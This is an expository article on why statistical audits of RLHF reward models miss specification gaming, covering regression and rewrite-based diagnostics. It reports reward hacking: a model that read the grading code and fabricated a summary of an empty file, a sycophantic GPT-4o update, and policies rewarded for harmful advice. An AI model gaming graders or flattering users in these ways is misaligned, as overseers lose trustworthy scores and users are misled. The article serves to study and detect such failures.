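# Limits of surface-level statistical attribution for detecting specification gaming in reward models

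## What a reward model audit is meant to find

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to measure how good the response is. Developers use this score in place of human judgement when they train a large language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants, or choose among its outputs. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People's judgements reach the language model only through the score, so an error in the score can become a fault in the language model. Auditors examine reward models to find such errors.

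Most audits look for biases toward visible features of an answer, such as length, bulleted lists or a cheerful tone. The usual tests detect these biases well but are much worse at detecting wrong answers that score well. Understanding why requires knowing how the score is produced and how developers use it.

### From comparisons to a score

Developers begin by having annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. They collect comparisons because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asked who the South African president was. One model gave only the name Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change,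 and advised the user to check a recent source. The annotator preferred the Ramaphosa answer.

The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the preferred response, $y_l$ for the other one, and $r(x,y)$ for the score. The probability that an annotator prefers $y_w$ is then

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

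Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives 73 per cent, and a lead of three points gives 95 per cent. Developers choose the model's parameters to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that converts its final internal state into one number. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 dimensions for that state in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and 12,288 in GPT-3. The score can depend on anything those dimensions encode, which is much more than the few features an auditor is likely to measure.

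Only differences in score enter the formula. Adding ten points to every response to a given prompt changes no probability, so a score of 4.2 means nothing on its own. The comparisons also don't show why one answer beat another. In the PRISM example, the winning answer was correct, but it was also longer and more cautious, and a score that rewarded any one of these properties would explain the annotator's choice. More data helps only if it contains pairs in which the winning answer has some of these properties but not others. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, conclude more generally that many reward functions explain the same preference data, and that a spurious feature can therefore be indistinguishable from a relevant one.

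### What developers do with the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-$n$ sampling, which doesn't change the language model. The language model produces $n$ responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score.

In training, by contrast, an algorithm adjusts the language model (the policy, in the vocabulary of the field) so that its responses score higher. With nothing to hold it back, the policy could drift towards whatever text happens to score best, however strange. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, normally the model as it stood after the previous stage of training. The quantity they maximise is

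$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference policy, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ that equals zero when they are the same. Lambert describes this penalty as the most popular safeguard of its kind as of 2026. The best possible policy under this objective has an exact form:

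$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The formula multiplies the probability that the reference policy gives each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the score, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The policy stays near the reference when the constant $\beta$ is large, but as $\beta$ shrinks, even modest differences in score can outweigh the reference probabilities.

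Suppose the reference policy produces a certain kind of response once in 10,000 attempts, and the reward model scores it one point above everything else. With $\beta = 1$, its share of the optimal policy's output is just under 3 in 10,000. With $\beta = 0.1$, its odds against all other responses are multiplied by about 22,000, and its share rises to about 69 per cent. Best-of-16 sampling from the reference policy would select it for fewer than two prompts in a thousand. Real training runs only approximate the optimum, but a flaw that is rare in the reference policy's outputs can become the main behaviour of a trained policy.

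The scale of the scores also matters. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so two reward models that rank every pair of responses identically can still lead to different policies, as Lamparth and colleagues note. An audit that checks only rankings cannot detect this difference.

### Specification gaming

The proxy reward is the score a reward model gives, and the true reward is the quality its designers wanted it to measure. Problems arise when the two differ. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm instead flipped the red block upside down. Learning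 the reward from people does not remove the problem. In another example, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object but hovered between the object and the camera, and the human evaluator mistook this for a grasp.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) uses a working definition of specification gaming as an action that developers or users did not intend and that scores highly under an evaluation function. The paper notes that "reward hacking", the more common term in the formal literature, sometimes refers only to what happens in training and sometimes to any exploitation of an evaluation. For a reward model, specification gaming is behaviour that earns a high proxy reward while failing the reward's intended purpose. An exploit is a property or strategy that raises the proxy reward without raising the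 true reward. Lambert's examples include verbose, confident-sounding answers that help no more than plain ones, and repeated rare tokens (the word fragments that language models work with) that happen to raise the score.

Lambert also distinguishes gaming a reward model from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. A policy that games a reward model earns higher scores on new prompts too, but the score no longer reflects what it was meant to measure.

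How bad must the mismatch be before a reward model counts as defective? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a demanding answer. Let $J_{\mathrm{proxy}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\mathrm{true}}(\pi)$ be the average proxy and true reward that a policy earns. The proxy is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

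$$J_{\mathrm{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\mathrm{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\mathrm{true}}(\pi) > J_{\mathrm{true}}(\pi').$$

An imperfect proxy can pass this test. In their example, a household robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point. If the proxy leaves out the kitchen, no switch from one set of cleaned rooms to another raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because switching from cleaning the other two rooms to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy reward from zero to one and lowers the true reward from two to one.

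Whether a proxy is hackable depends on which policies are allowed. If the robot may act at random, even the proxy that omits only the kitchen is hackable. Cleaning the attic half the time and nothing otherwise earns more proxy reward than always cleaning the kitchen, but only half the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all policies are allowed, including random ones, a non-constant proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does. Language models sample their words at random, so practically every reward model is hackable in this sense, and an auditor who reported only that would tell the developer very little.

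*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, gives a definition closer to practice. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, and the optimised policy counts as reward hacking when it earns less true reward than the reference policy. In their traffic example, the proxy is average speed, the true goal is short commutes, and the reference policy is typical human driving. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes the condition as $J_{\mathrm{true}}(\pi^*) < J_{\mathrm{true}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ and describes it as less strict than the definition of Skalse and colleagues. The condition misses some real faults. For example, a policy that exploits the reward model by padding every answer may still earn more true reward than its reference if its answers have also become more accurate.

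### Dependence, exploit and uptake

A typical audit finding, such as "the reward model is biased towards length", combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is dependence, meaning that the score varies with the feature. An auditor can establish this from scores alone. The second is that the dependence is an exploit, meaning that the feature can raise the score without raising the true reward. Establishing this also requires some measure of true quality, such as known answers or careful human grading. The third is uptake, meaning that optimising against the score will make a policy show more of the feature. Uptake depends on the reference policy and on $\beta$ or $n$, and the most direct evidence for it comes from optimising a policy against the score.

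If long answers score higher on the audit data, the score depends on length, at least on those data. Lamparth and colleagues stress that measured reliance is a statistic of the reward model, the chosen features and the data together, so the same model can give a different figure on other prompts. The score may still be tracking completeness, as its designers intended, because many of the prompts may ask for proofs or repair instructions, where a complete answer is longer than an incomplete one. Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious only if, given the prompt and the other features, it carries no further information about the expected true reward, and length often does carry some.

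Now suppose the auditor shows that pure padding, such as restating the question, adds 0.1 points to the reward without making the answer more useful. Padding is then an exploit, but how much the trained policy uses it depends on $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, optimal training raises the odds of a padded answer over a plain one by about a tenth, which few users would notice. With $\beta = 0.02$, it multiplies those odds by nearly 150.

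Whether a policy learns a behaviour that the reward model favours can also depend on what else the developer rewards or penalises. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, against the same learned reward model with and without an added length penalty. Without the penalty, the policy's expressed confidence and factual accuracy stayed at the starting model's level. With it, answers became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident, and accuracy fell on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Any credit the reward model gave to confident wording therefore had little effect on the policy until the length penalty was added.

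### Surface features and non-surface exploits

A surface feature is a property of the response text that one can identify without judging whether the content is right. Length, formatting and tone are surface features. A program can count words or headings, and a reader who knows nothing about medicine can tell that a medical answer sounds cheerful. A non-surface exploit is one that does not reduce to the level of one or a few such features. Several behaviours that auditors care about fall on both sides of this distinction.

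Sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear, is the most awkward case because only part of it shows in the wording. Lamparth and colleagues list it with politeness and hedging among response attributes, which fits flattery, effusive agreement and needless apology. Lambert recalls an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, after which the model responded with admiration to a user who claimed to be both a god and a prophet. Counting words of praise would catch that response, but not a sober reply that goes along with a false premise. The same reply, "Yes, that dose is within the usual range", can be correct for one patient and dangerous for another. Whether such a reply is sycophantic depends on the question and the facts, so no measurement of the reply alone can detect it.

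An auditor can easily measure the surface part of confident tone by counting hedges such as "probably" and "I think". If the reward rises as hedges disappear, it depends on tone. Whether that is harmful depends on how often the confident answers are right. It is reasonable to state plainly that water boils at 100 degrees Celsius at sea level. The substantive fault is stating a guess with the same confidence, and the auditor needs to know the correct answers to detect it.

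Fabricated citations are the hardest to detect from surface features. Two answers to a legal question might each cite a case with the parties, court and year in proper form, when only one of the cases exists. Any count an auditor is likely to make would be the same for both answers, so the auditor would have to look up the cases to find the difference. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues observed something similar in a test with a simple rule-based grader. One of the files that a language model had to summarise was empty, and the grading code checked little more than whether an answer was present and in the right format. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the grading code, invented a summary of the missing article in the required format, and scored well. A reward model that has learned what a good citation looks like, but not whether it is true, can be exploited in much the same way.

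An auditor needs to know which part of a behaviour a test measures, because a result of "no sycophancy bias" may mean only that praise does not raise the score.

### Diagnostic scope

Auditors mostly use two kinds of test. In a regression diagnostic, the auditor regresses the reward on measured features and treats each coefficient as a measure of how much the model relies on that feature. In a perturbation diagnostic, the auditor edits a response, scores it again and attributes the change in reward to the edit.

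Either kind of test has a diagnostic scope, which is the set of exploits, inputs and policies for which someone has shown that the test detects a problem when one exists. A problem is not within that scope just because the test could in principle respond to it, or because the test has found something else in the past.

How much evidence a clean result provides depends on which flaws the test can detect. Suppose a test raises an alarm for 90 of every 100 reward models with a length exploit and, wrongly, for 5 of every 100 without one. If it raises no alarm, the odds that the model has a length exploit fall by a factor of 9.5. Now suppose none of the test's features differs between real and invented citations. The test is then equally likely to raise no alarm whether or not the model rewards invented citations, so the odds of that flaw don't change, even though the report lists both results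 as "no bias found".

The same reasoning applies to inputs and policies. Success on short chat questions doesn't show that a test works on legal advice. And if the auditor tried the test only on responses from the reference policy, nobody yet knows how it performs on the responses that optimisation will lead to, which the reference policy may almost never have produced.

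## Regressing reward on measured features

The regression diagnostic takes fewer resources than the other common test because it needs only scores for existing responses and a way to measure some of their features.

### The procedure

An auditor first chooses which features to measure, usually ones that the preference data or earlier audits make suspect. Length is an obvious candidate. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier work which found that the longer response won 56 to 63 per cent of comparisons in open preference datasets, and that this mild imbalance led to a strong correlation between length and score in reward models trained on such data.

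The auditor then measures each feature on every response in the audit distribution, the fixed set of prompts and responses used for the test, and finds the weighted sum of features that comes closest to the scores. Write $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_K$ for the features and $\Phi$ for the list of them as a vector. The weights that minimise the average squared error have an exact formula:

$$g = \big(\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi\, r], \qquad r(x,y) = \sum_i g_i\,\phi_i(x,y) + e(x,y).$$

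The term $\mathbb{E}[\Phi r]$ measures how each feature varies with the reward, and the inverse matrix corrects for how the features vary with one another. Lamparth and colleagues call $g$ the linear reliance of the reward model on the features. For a single feature measured from its mean, $g$ is the covariance of the feature and the reward divided by the feature's variance. If length is counted in hundreds of words, a weight of 0.3 on length means an extra 100 words goes with an extra 0.3 points of reward among audit responses that are alike on the other listed features.

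The leftover term $e$ is the residual. If the regression includes a constant, the explained variance is $R^2 = 1 - \mathrm{Var}(e)/\mathrm{Var}(r)$. An $R^2$ of 0.4 means that the features account for 40 per cent of the variance in scores.

The last step is to inspect the residual. Least squares always leaves a residual uncorrelated with every feature on the list, so those features can't explain any of it in a second regression. The auditor has to read the responses that score far above or below what their features predict and look for something missing from the list.

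An auditor who has several responses to each prompt should usually regress differences in reward on differences in features between responses to the same prompt. Suppose a reward model gives every answer to a factual question 1 point and every essay 6 points, whatever the length. The factual answers are 50 and 100 words long, and the essays are 500 and 550. A regression across all four responses gives about 1.1 points per 100 words, but a regression on the differences within each prompt gives zero, because longer responses to the same prompt earn no more reward. Lamparth and colleagues point out that adding a constant to all scores for one prompt can change the linear reliance but leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The 1.1-point slope is therefore a false alarm, since it comes from a difference between prompts that no policy can exploit.

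### Omitted variables

Each coefficient holds the other listed features fixed, but an unlisted property can still vary with length, and part of its effect then ends up in the length coefficient. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Let the reward be

$$R = C + bL,$$

where $C$ is the quality of the content, which nobody has measured, and $L$ is length. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation in the audit data is $\rho$. The number $b$ is what an auditor wants to know: how much the score rises when a response gets one standard deviation longer and its quality stays the same. Regressing $R$ on $L$ alone gives

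$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(C+bL,\,L)}{\mathrm{Var}(L)} = b + \rho.$$

With $b = 0$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the slope is 0.5 and length explains 25 per cent of the variance. An auditor would therefore report a substantial length bias even though the reward model has none.

With $b = 0.5$ and $\rho = -0.5$, the slope is zero and length explains none of the variance in reward, even though one standard deviation of padding adds half a point. A negative correlation like this can easily arise in audit data. If half the responses come from a strong model that answers briefly and correctly, and half from a weak one that rambles, better answers will tend to be shorter.

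On an audit set where longer answers tend to be better, so that $\rho = 0.5$, the same reward model, still with $b = 0.5$, gives a slope of 1 instead of 0. If the auditor could add $C$ to the feature list, both audit sets would give the correct length coefficient of 0.5. Because the coefficient depends on the reward model, the feature list and the data, an auditor should report all three.

A larger sample shrinks the random error around $b + \rho$ but doesn't change the gap between $b + \rho$ and $b$. Large samples can also mislead a careless reader, because tiny correlations become statistically significant. With about 75,000 observations, a correlation of 0.0072 passes the conventional 5 per cent test.

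This problem is an instance of a general rule in causal inference. Fokoué (2026) explains in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* that when there are confounders (variables that influence both a supposed cause and its effect), observing that something has a certain value has different consequences from setting it to that value. To estimate $b$ directly, an auditor would need a perturbation diagnostic that changes the length and keeps the content fixed.

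A feature can also have a zero coefficient when the score depends on it nonlinearly. Suppose the score is highest at average length and falls off equally on both sides, as $-L^2$ does when $L$ is length measured from the mean. If the lengths in the audit set are spread symmetrically around their mean, the slope and the explained variance are both zero, even though length alone determines the score. Adding $L^2$ to the list of features would reveal the dependence, but the auditor would have to think of including it.

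### Why feature lists stay near the surface

An auditor can fix the omission of $C$ by adding it to the feature list, since least squares works with any number that can be attached to a response. In practice, though, the lists hold surface features. Lamparth and colleagues even define a feature as a function that captures "an interpretable surface attribute of a response". Wang and colleagues used counts of characters, words, paragraphs, bullets, numbered items, headings and words in capitals, plus a refusal flag that a program sets when it finds phrases such as "I must decline".

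The plainest reason to measure surface features is speed. The audit by Wang and colleagues covered 74,508 preference pairs, or 149,016 responses. A program can quickly count the words in all of them, but a person who took five minutes to check the content of each would need about 12,400 hours.

Surface features also exist for every prompt. A poem, a proof and a recipe all have a word count, but whether the cited cases are real applies only to responses that cite cases, and whether each step follows applies mainly to proofs and similar arguments. A regression over mixed prompts needs a value for every feature in every response, so researchers tend to drop features that apply to only a few responses without first checking whether they matter.

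To include correctness in the feature list, an auditor needs the judgement that the reward model was built to replace, at least for the audit set. If a reliable measure of quality existed that was easy to apply to every response, the developer could train the policy on that measure and drop the reward model.

The difficulty does not arise for some tasks, because a program can check the answer. RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether reward models prefer right answers to wrong ones written in various styles, has 529 mathematics prompts with known answers and 228 coding prompts with automatic tests. An auditor can include correctness in the regression for prompts like these. Medical advice, legal argument and summaries of long documents mostly have no comparable check.

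### Scoring quality with a language model

Researchers can have another language model rate each response for accuracy or sycophancy and include the rating as a feature. This lets the regression cover features that a program can't count, but it also introduces that model's rating errors, whose effect depends on the kind of error.

Suppose the judge's score is $M = C + kL + u$, where $k$ is the judge's own bias towards length and $u$ is random error with variance $s^2$. Regressing $R = C + bL$ on both $M$ and $L$ gives a length coefficient of

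$$b + \rho(1-\lambda) - \lambda k, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1-\rho^2}{1-\rho^2+s^2}.$$

Some of the variation in the judge's score remains after removing what length predicts, and $\lambda$ is the fraction of that remaining variation that reflects real quality.

Because the judge's score contains random error, it only partly replaces the missing $C$. In the earlier false alarm, $b = 0$ and $\rho = 0.5$. If the judge has no length bias but has an error variance of 0.75, then $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the length coefficient is 0.25, so half of the false length effect remains.

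Bias in the judge is harder to notice. With no random error, the coefficient is $b - k$. If the judge favours long answers exactly as much as the reward model does, the coefficient is zero and the length bias goes undetected. If only the judge favours them, a fair reward model appears to penalise length. Shared bias is a realistic worry because reward models usually start as language models themselves, and the judge may have learned from similar preference data.

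The same thing can happen with faults that no listed feature measures. If the judge and the reward model both give credit for invented citations, the judge's "quality" score includes that credit. In the regression, reward then follows quality closely, and the responses with invented citations don't stand out in the residuals. A judge that is uniformly too lenient does much less harm, because adding half a point to every rating changes only the constant term.

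### A harmfulness score in three settings

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) put a judge's score into a regression of this kind. They used reinforcement learning to train 11 language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The reward came from the judge, a language model prompted to predict how satisfied a simulated user would be, so their results may not carry over to a reward model trained on comparisons. Half of the simulated users were "gameable", meaning they preferred responses that would please them now and harm them later.

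The study had three settings. In Therapy Talk, the chatbot coaches people with continuing problems such as substance abuse. In Action Advice, a general-purpose chatbot answers people who are considering something harmful for the first time. In Political QA, users ask about politics and like to hear their own views. A second language model rated how much each response encouraged the harmful behaviour or, in Political QA, matched the user's ideology. Using 15,636 responses to gameable users, the researchers regressed the reward on this harmfulness score alone, then added nine text features.

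| Setting | Responses | Variance explained by harmfulness score | With text features added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political QA | 5,028 | 65.2% | 69.8% |
| Action Advice | 5,080 | 29.1% | 47.7% |
| Therapy Talk | 5,528 | 5.4% | 24.1% |

Eshuijs and colleagues warn against concluding that the reward hardly favours harmful responses in Therapy Talk. Responses there had low harmfulness scores to begin with, and a feature that barely varies can't explain much variance, however strongly the reward responds to it. Suppose the reward is the harmfulness score $H$ plus unrelated influences with variance 1. $H$ explains 67 per cent of the variance in reward if its own variance in the audit data is 2, but less than 5 per cent if its variance is 0.05. In both cases one extra unit of harm adds exactly one point of reward, so a policy that learned to produce harmful responses would be rewarded for it.

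High explained variance also gives only limited reassurance. In Political QA, the researchers had told the reward judge that users prefer answers that match their ideology, and the harmfulness score measured just that. They therefore knew what to measure, whereas an auditor facing an unfamiliar reward model does not. Even a feature list that explains most of the variance can miss serious exploits. A trick that adds three standard deviations to the reward but appears in only one response in a thousand accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variance.

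Eshuijs and colleagues chose the text features by looking at responses whose rewards differed most from the reward expected from their harmfulness scores. This sensible approach turned up some plausible patterns. Cautious phrases such as "important to consider" lowered the reward in all three settings, and in Therapy Talk their coefficient was larger than that of the harmfulness score. Asking the user questions raised the reward in both advice settings. The features explained an extra 19 percentage points of variance in Action Advice and Therapy Talk, but they might explain less in new responses because the researchers chose them by looking at mismatches in these ones.

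The researchers counted words such as "however" and "although" as a sign of balance, and expected users who wanted agreement to dislike them. In Political QA, these words raised the reward more than any other text feature. This may be because many of the sampled responses described the opposing view first and then used the contrast to explain why the user was right. A word count doesn't show how the words are used, so an auditor with only the coefficient might have reported that the reward favours balanced answers.

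When two features nearly duplicate each other, a small coefficient on one of them is poor evidence that it doesn't affect the reward. The researchers measured questions in two overlapping ways, by the number of question marks and by the rate of questions beginning with words like "what" or "how". Only the rate had a significant effect in Action Advice, and only the number of question marks did in Therapy Talk. They note that the regression may have assigned the shared effect to one measure in each case.

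Eshuijs and colleagues standardised the reward within each setting to compare coefficients, but equal coefficients can represent different amounts of raw reward. The reward's standard deviation was 0.84 points in Action Advice and 2.73 in Political QA, so a coefficient of 0.1 represents 0.08 points in Action Advice and 0.27 in Political QA. At the same $\beta$, the larger reward difference influences the policy much more.

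To check the harmfulness judge, three of the researchers rated 150 responses without seeing its scores. The judge's ranking agreed with theirs about as well as one person's ranking agreed with the others' (average correlations of 0.83 and 0.82). But its ratings were lower on the five-point scale, averaging 1.7 against the humans' 2.1 in Therapy Talk and 2.5 against 3.3 in Action Advice. A constant gap wouldn't change the coefficients, but errors that vary with caution phrases or length would, and overall agreement figures don't show whether the judge makes such errors.

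### Surface features in 74,508 preference pairs

The other study is much larger, but its outcome variable is not the reward. Wang and colleagues wanted to make a reward model less dependent on style by reweighting its training pairs. They trained a model on the Skywork preference dataset and estimated how giving each training pair more weight would change the model's errors on RM-Bench. From these estimates they computed weights meant to improve accuracy on hard cases, where the wrong answer has the longer or more elaborate style, while accepting some loss of accuracy on easy cases, where style favours the right answer. Retraining with these weights raised accuracy on the hard cases from 42.4 to 56.6 per cent and lowered it on the easy cases from 87.6 to 73.6 per cent.

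The researchers correlated each pair's weight with the difference in each surface feature between the chosen and rejected responses. A correlation is the slope of a regression with one standardised feature and a standardised outcome. Word count had the strongest correlation, at $-0.228$, so pairs in which the chosen response was much longer tended to get less weight. Squaring this correlation shows that the difference in word count explains about 5 per cent of the variance in the weights.

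Numbered lists, bullets and headings had weak negative correlations, between $-0.06$ and $-0.08$, which were largely a by-product of length. Among the 17,029 pairs whose responses differed by fewer than 30 words, the correlation for numbered lists went from $-0.075$ to $-0.006$, and the one for bullets from $-0.073$ to $+0.005$. Length was an omitted variable that the researchers could count and hold nearly constant, but matching pairs on quality would require judging quality first.

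Length explained 5 per cent. The other 95 per cent could have been noise, but a comparison by Wang and colleagues is evidence against this. They built weights from length alone, at a strength matched to the original weights, and retrained. Accuracy rose to 72 per cent on the hard cases but fell to 46 per cent on the easy ones. Accuracy on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, fell by 9.4 points, compared with 1.5 points for the original weights. The researchers ran this once and did not tune its strength, so a gentler length correction might do better. A second set of weights, built from finer targets, provides stronger evidence. Its correlation with length was close to zero, yet retraining with it still improved accuracy on the hard cases by about 10 points. These weights contained useful information that length did not capture, and a regression on length would have left all of it in the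 residual.

The researchers identified one part of that remainder. The model retrained with the first set of weights did badly on prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, where a full answer should score higher than a refusal. They looked for similar pairs in the training data and found 2,112 in which the rejected response was a refusal and the chosen one was more than twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, against 0.97 for the whole dataset. Pairs with the same difference in length, but whose rejected response was not a refusal, averaged 0.56, so length accounted for roughly 60 per cent of the drop from 0.97 to 0.27 and refusal for much of the rest.

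To test the explanation, they reset the weights of those 2,112 pairs to 1 and retrained. On the easy version of the harmless prompts, the loss in accuracy shrank from 44 points to 13. A benchmark failure had led them to examine refusals, but only the retraining showed that the low weights on those pairs caused most of the loss.

### Shapley values and the impossibility theorems

Auditors sometimes use attribution methods to divide a single score among features. The best known are Shapley values, which come from game theory. To calculate them, an auditor starts from a baseline, such as an average response, and replaces its features with those of the actual response one at a time. The auditor does this in every possible order and averages the change in score that each feature makes. These shares add up to the difference between the response's score and the baseline's, a property called completeness.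 Shapley values are also linear, meaning that a feature's share for the sum of two models is the sum of its shares for each model.

The usual version of Shapley values adds nothing to a fitted linear regression. Each feature's share is its coefficient times the distance of its value from the mean, so a coefficient inflated by an omitted variable gives an inflated share. Shapley values for the words of a response can show that much of the score came from the name of a legal case, but not whether the case exists.

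*Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that Shapley values and several related methods give importance to "suppressor" variables, which have no statistical association with the thing a model is meant to predict. Suppose a reward model counts the specific claims in an answer, and this count equals quality plus length. If the model subtracts length, the score equals quality. Length then gets a negative Shapley value in long answers, even though the score doesn't vary with length. An auditor could easily report a bias against long answers when the model is only removing the effect of length from the claim count.

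The most general result is in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024), which proves that for moderately rich classes of models, including neural networks, any complete and linear attribution method can fail to improve on random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. Such methods include SHAP, the standard software version of Shapley values, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a baseline to the input.

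Suppose a reward depends only on length, the baseline is 100 words, and a 300-word answer scores two points above the baseline. Completeness requires the share for length to be two points. That share is the same whether the reward is still rising at 300 words or peaked at 250 and is now falling, so an auditor can't use it to determine whether a slightly longer answer would score higher.

The theorems show that Shapley values can mislead when the class of possible models is rich enough and nothing else narrows it down, not that they mislead on every reward model. The theorems also don't directly cover the regression diagnostic, whose coefficients leave a residual and so don't add up to the score. Omitted variables are a more pressing problem for regression.

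Bilodeau and colleagues also describe ways around this limitation. If the model is linear, the shares determine how it behaves. Gradients, which measure how fast the score changes at a given input, still give information about very small changes to that input. An auditor can also query the model repeatedly, for example by adding 50 words to the answer and scoring it again.

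## Editing responses and scoring them again

A regression analyzes existing responses, so it can attribute to length the effects of other features that longer answers share. A perturbation diagnostic changes the responses and scores them again. If an auditor adds 50 words of padding to an answer and its score rises by 0.2, the padding must be the cause, provided that nothing else changed. The main difficulty is making sure that nothing else changes.

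### The procedure

The auditor names an attribute, such as positive sentiment, and sorts the audit responses by whether they have it. A program or a language model then rewrites each response to add or remove the attribute without changing anything else. The auditor scores both versions, subtracts the score without the attribute from the score with it, averages these differences, and tests whether chance could easily have produced an average that large.

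This procedure estimates what statisticians call the average treatment effect. Let $Y(1)$ be the version of a response that has the attribute and $Y(0)$ an otherwise identical version that lacks it. Then

$$\mathrm{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\big].$$

The audit data contain only one of the two versions of each response, so the auditor has to make the other. Comparing the average scores of the positive and negative responses is easier, but these are different responses, which may also differ in length, spelling and accuracy.

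In the earlier example, the regression missed a length bias because the better answers were shorter. A perfect edit would lengthen each answer without changing its quality, so rescoring the edited answers would show the full half-point bias.

An attribute's average effect on the score can differ between responses that already have the attribute and responses that don't. Suppose 80 of 100 audit responses are plain paragraphs and 20 are lists. Turning a paragraph into a list adds 0.1 points on average, but the existing lists score an average of 0.6 points more than they would as paragraphs. The average effect over all 100 responses is $0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.2$. An auditor predicting how a policy that mostly writes paragraphs will change should use the 0.1, because most of its responses would gain only about that much from becoming lists. In any of these averages, positive effects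 on some prompts can also cancel negative effects on others.

### Why one rewrite is not enough

Programs can make simple edits, such as adding a heading, but changing the sentiment of a film review takes a language model. Language models rarely change only what the instruction mentions. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whichever attribute it was told to change.

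Suppose a negative review full of typos scores 2.0. The rewriter makes it positive and also fixes the typos, and the new version scores 2.9. The difference of 0.9 combines the effect of sentiment with the effect of spelling.

RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) deals with this by adding a second rewrite. The language model turns the positive version back into a negative one, which keeps the corrected spelling and scores 2.5. The auditor ignores the original score and compares the two rewrites. Both have clean spelling, so the 0.4 difference between their scores is the effect of sentiment, and the other 0.5 came from correcting the typos.

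Write $\mathrm{Re}(y, w)$ for a rewrite of $y$ that sets the attribute to $w$, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. For a response that starts without the attribute, RATE computes

$$R\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(y,1)\big) - R\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)\big).$$

For a response that starts with the attribute, the method subtracts the score of the first rewrite from the score of the second. Averaging over all responses gives the estimated treatment effect.

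Reber and colleagues prove that this estimate is correct on average under two main assumptions. Let $z$ stand for properties that rewriting leaves alone, such as topic, and $\xi$ for properties it may disturb, such as spelling. One assumption is that the disturbed properties follow the same distribution whichever way the rewriter switches the attribute. The other is additivity, meaning that the reward splits into two parts that don't interact:

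$$R = f(x, w, z) + g(x, \xi).$$

When the auditor subtracts one rewritten version's score from the other's, the two $g$ terms cancel because they have the same average, leaving $f(x,1,z) - f(x,0,z)$. Additivity also guarantees that this difference, measured on cleaned-up text, equals the effect the attribute would have had in the original text with its typos.

Reber and colleagues describe these conditions as sufficient and offer the theorem as proof that imperfect rewrites can give a correct causal estimate at all. An auditor still has to consider whether the conditions hold for a particular rewriter and reward model.

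### When the assumptions fail

Additivity fails if sentiment matters more in well-written reviews than in sloppy ones. The three scores in the example are compatible with the following reward model:

| | Negative | Positive | Effect of positive sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| With typos | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Typos fixed | 2.5 | 2.9 | 0.4 |

RATE still gives an effect of 0.4, but the true effect for the original review is 0.1. The auditor never sees the score of 2.1 for the positive version with typos, because the rewriter fixes the typos whenever it makes a review positive. If that score were 1.8, positive sentiment would lower the original review's score by 0.2, and RATE's estimate would have the wrong sign. Adding more reviews of the same kind would not help, because the rewriter would fix their typos too. The auditor can easily check for this problem by using a program to put typos back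 into the positive version and then scoring it.

The assumption about direction fails if the rewriter writes more when it praises a film than when it criticises one. Suppose positive versions are 20 words longer and the reward model adds 0.01 points per word. Then 0.2 points of the apparent sentiment effect come from length. A second rewrite doesn't remove them, because the rewriter still makes the positive version longer than the negative one.

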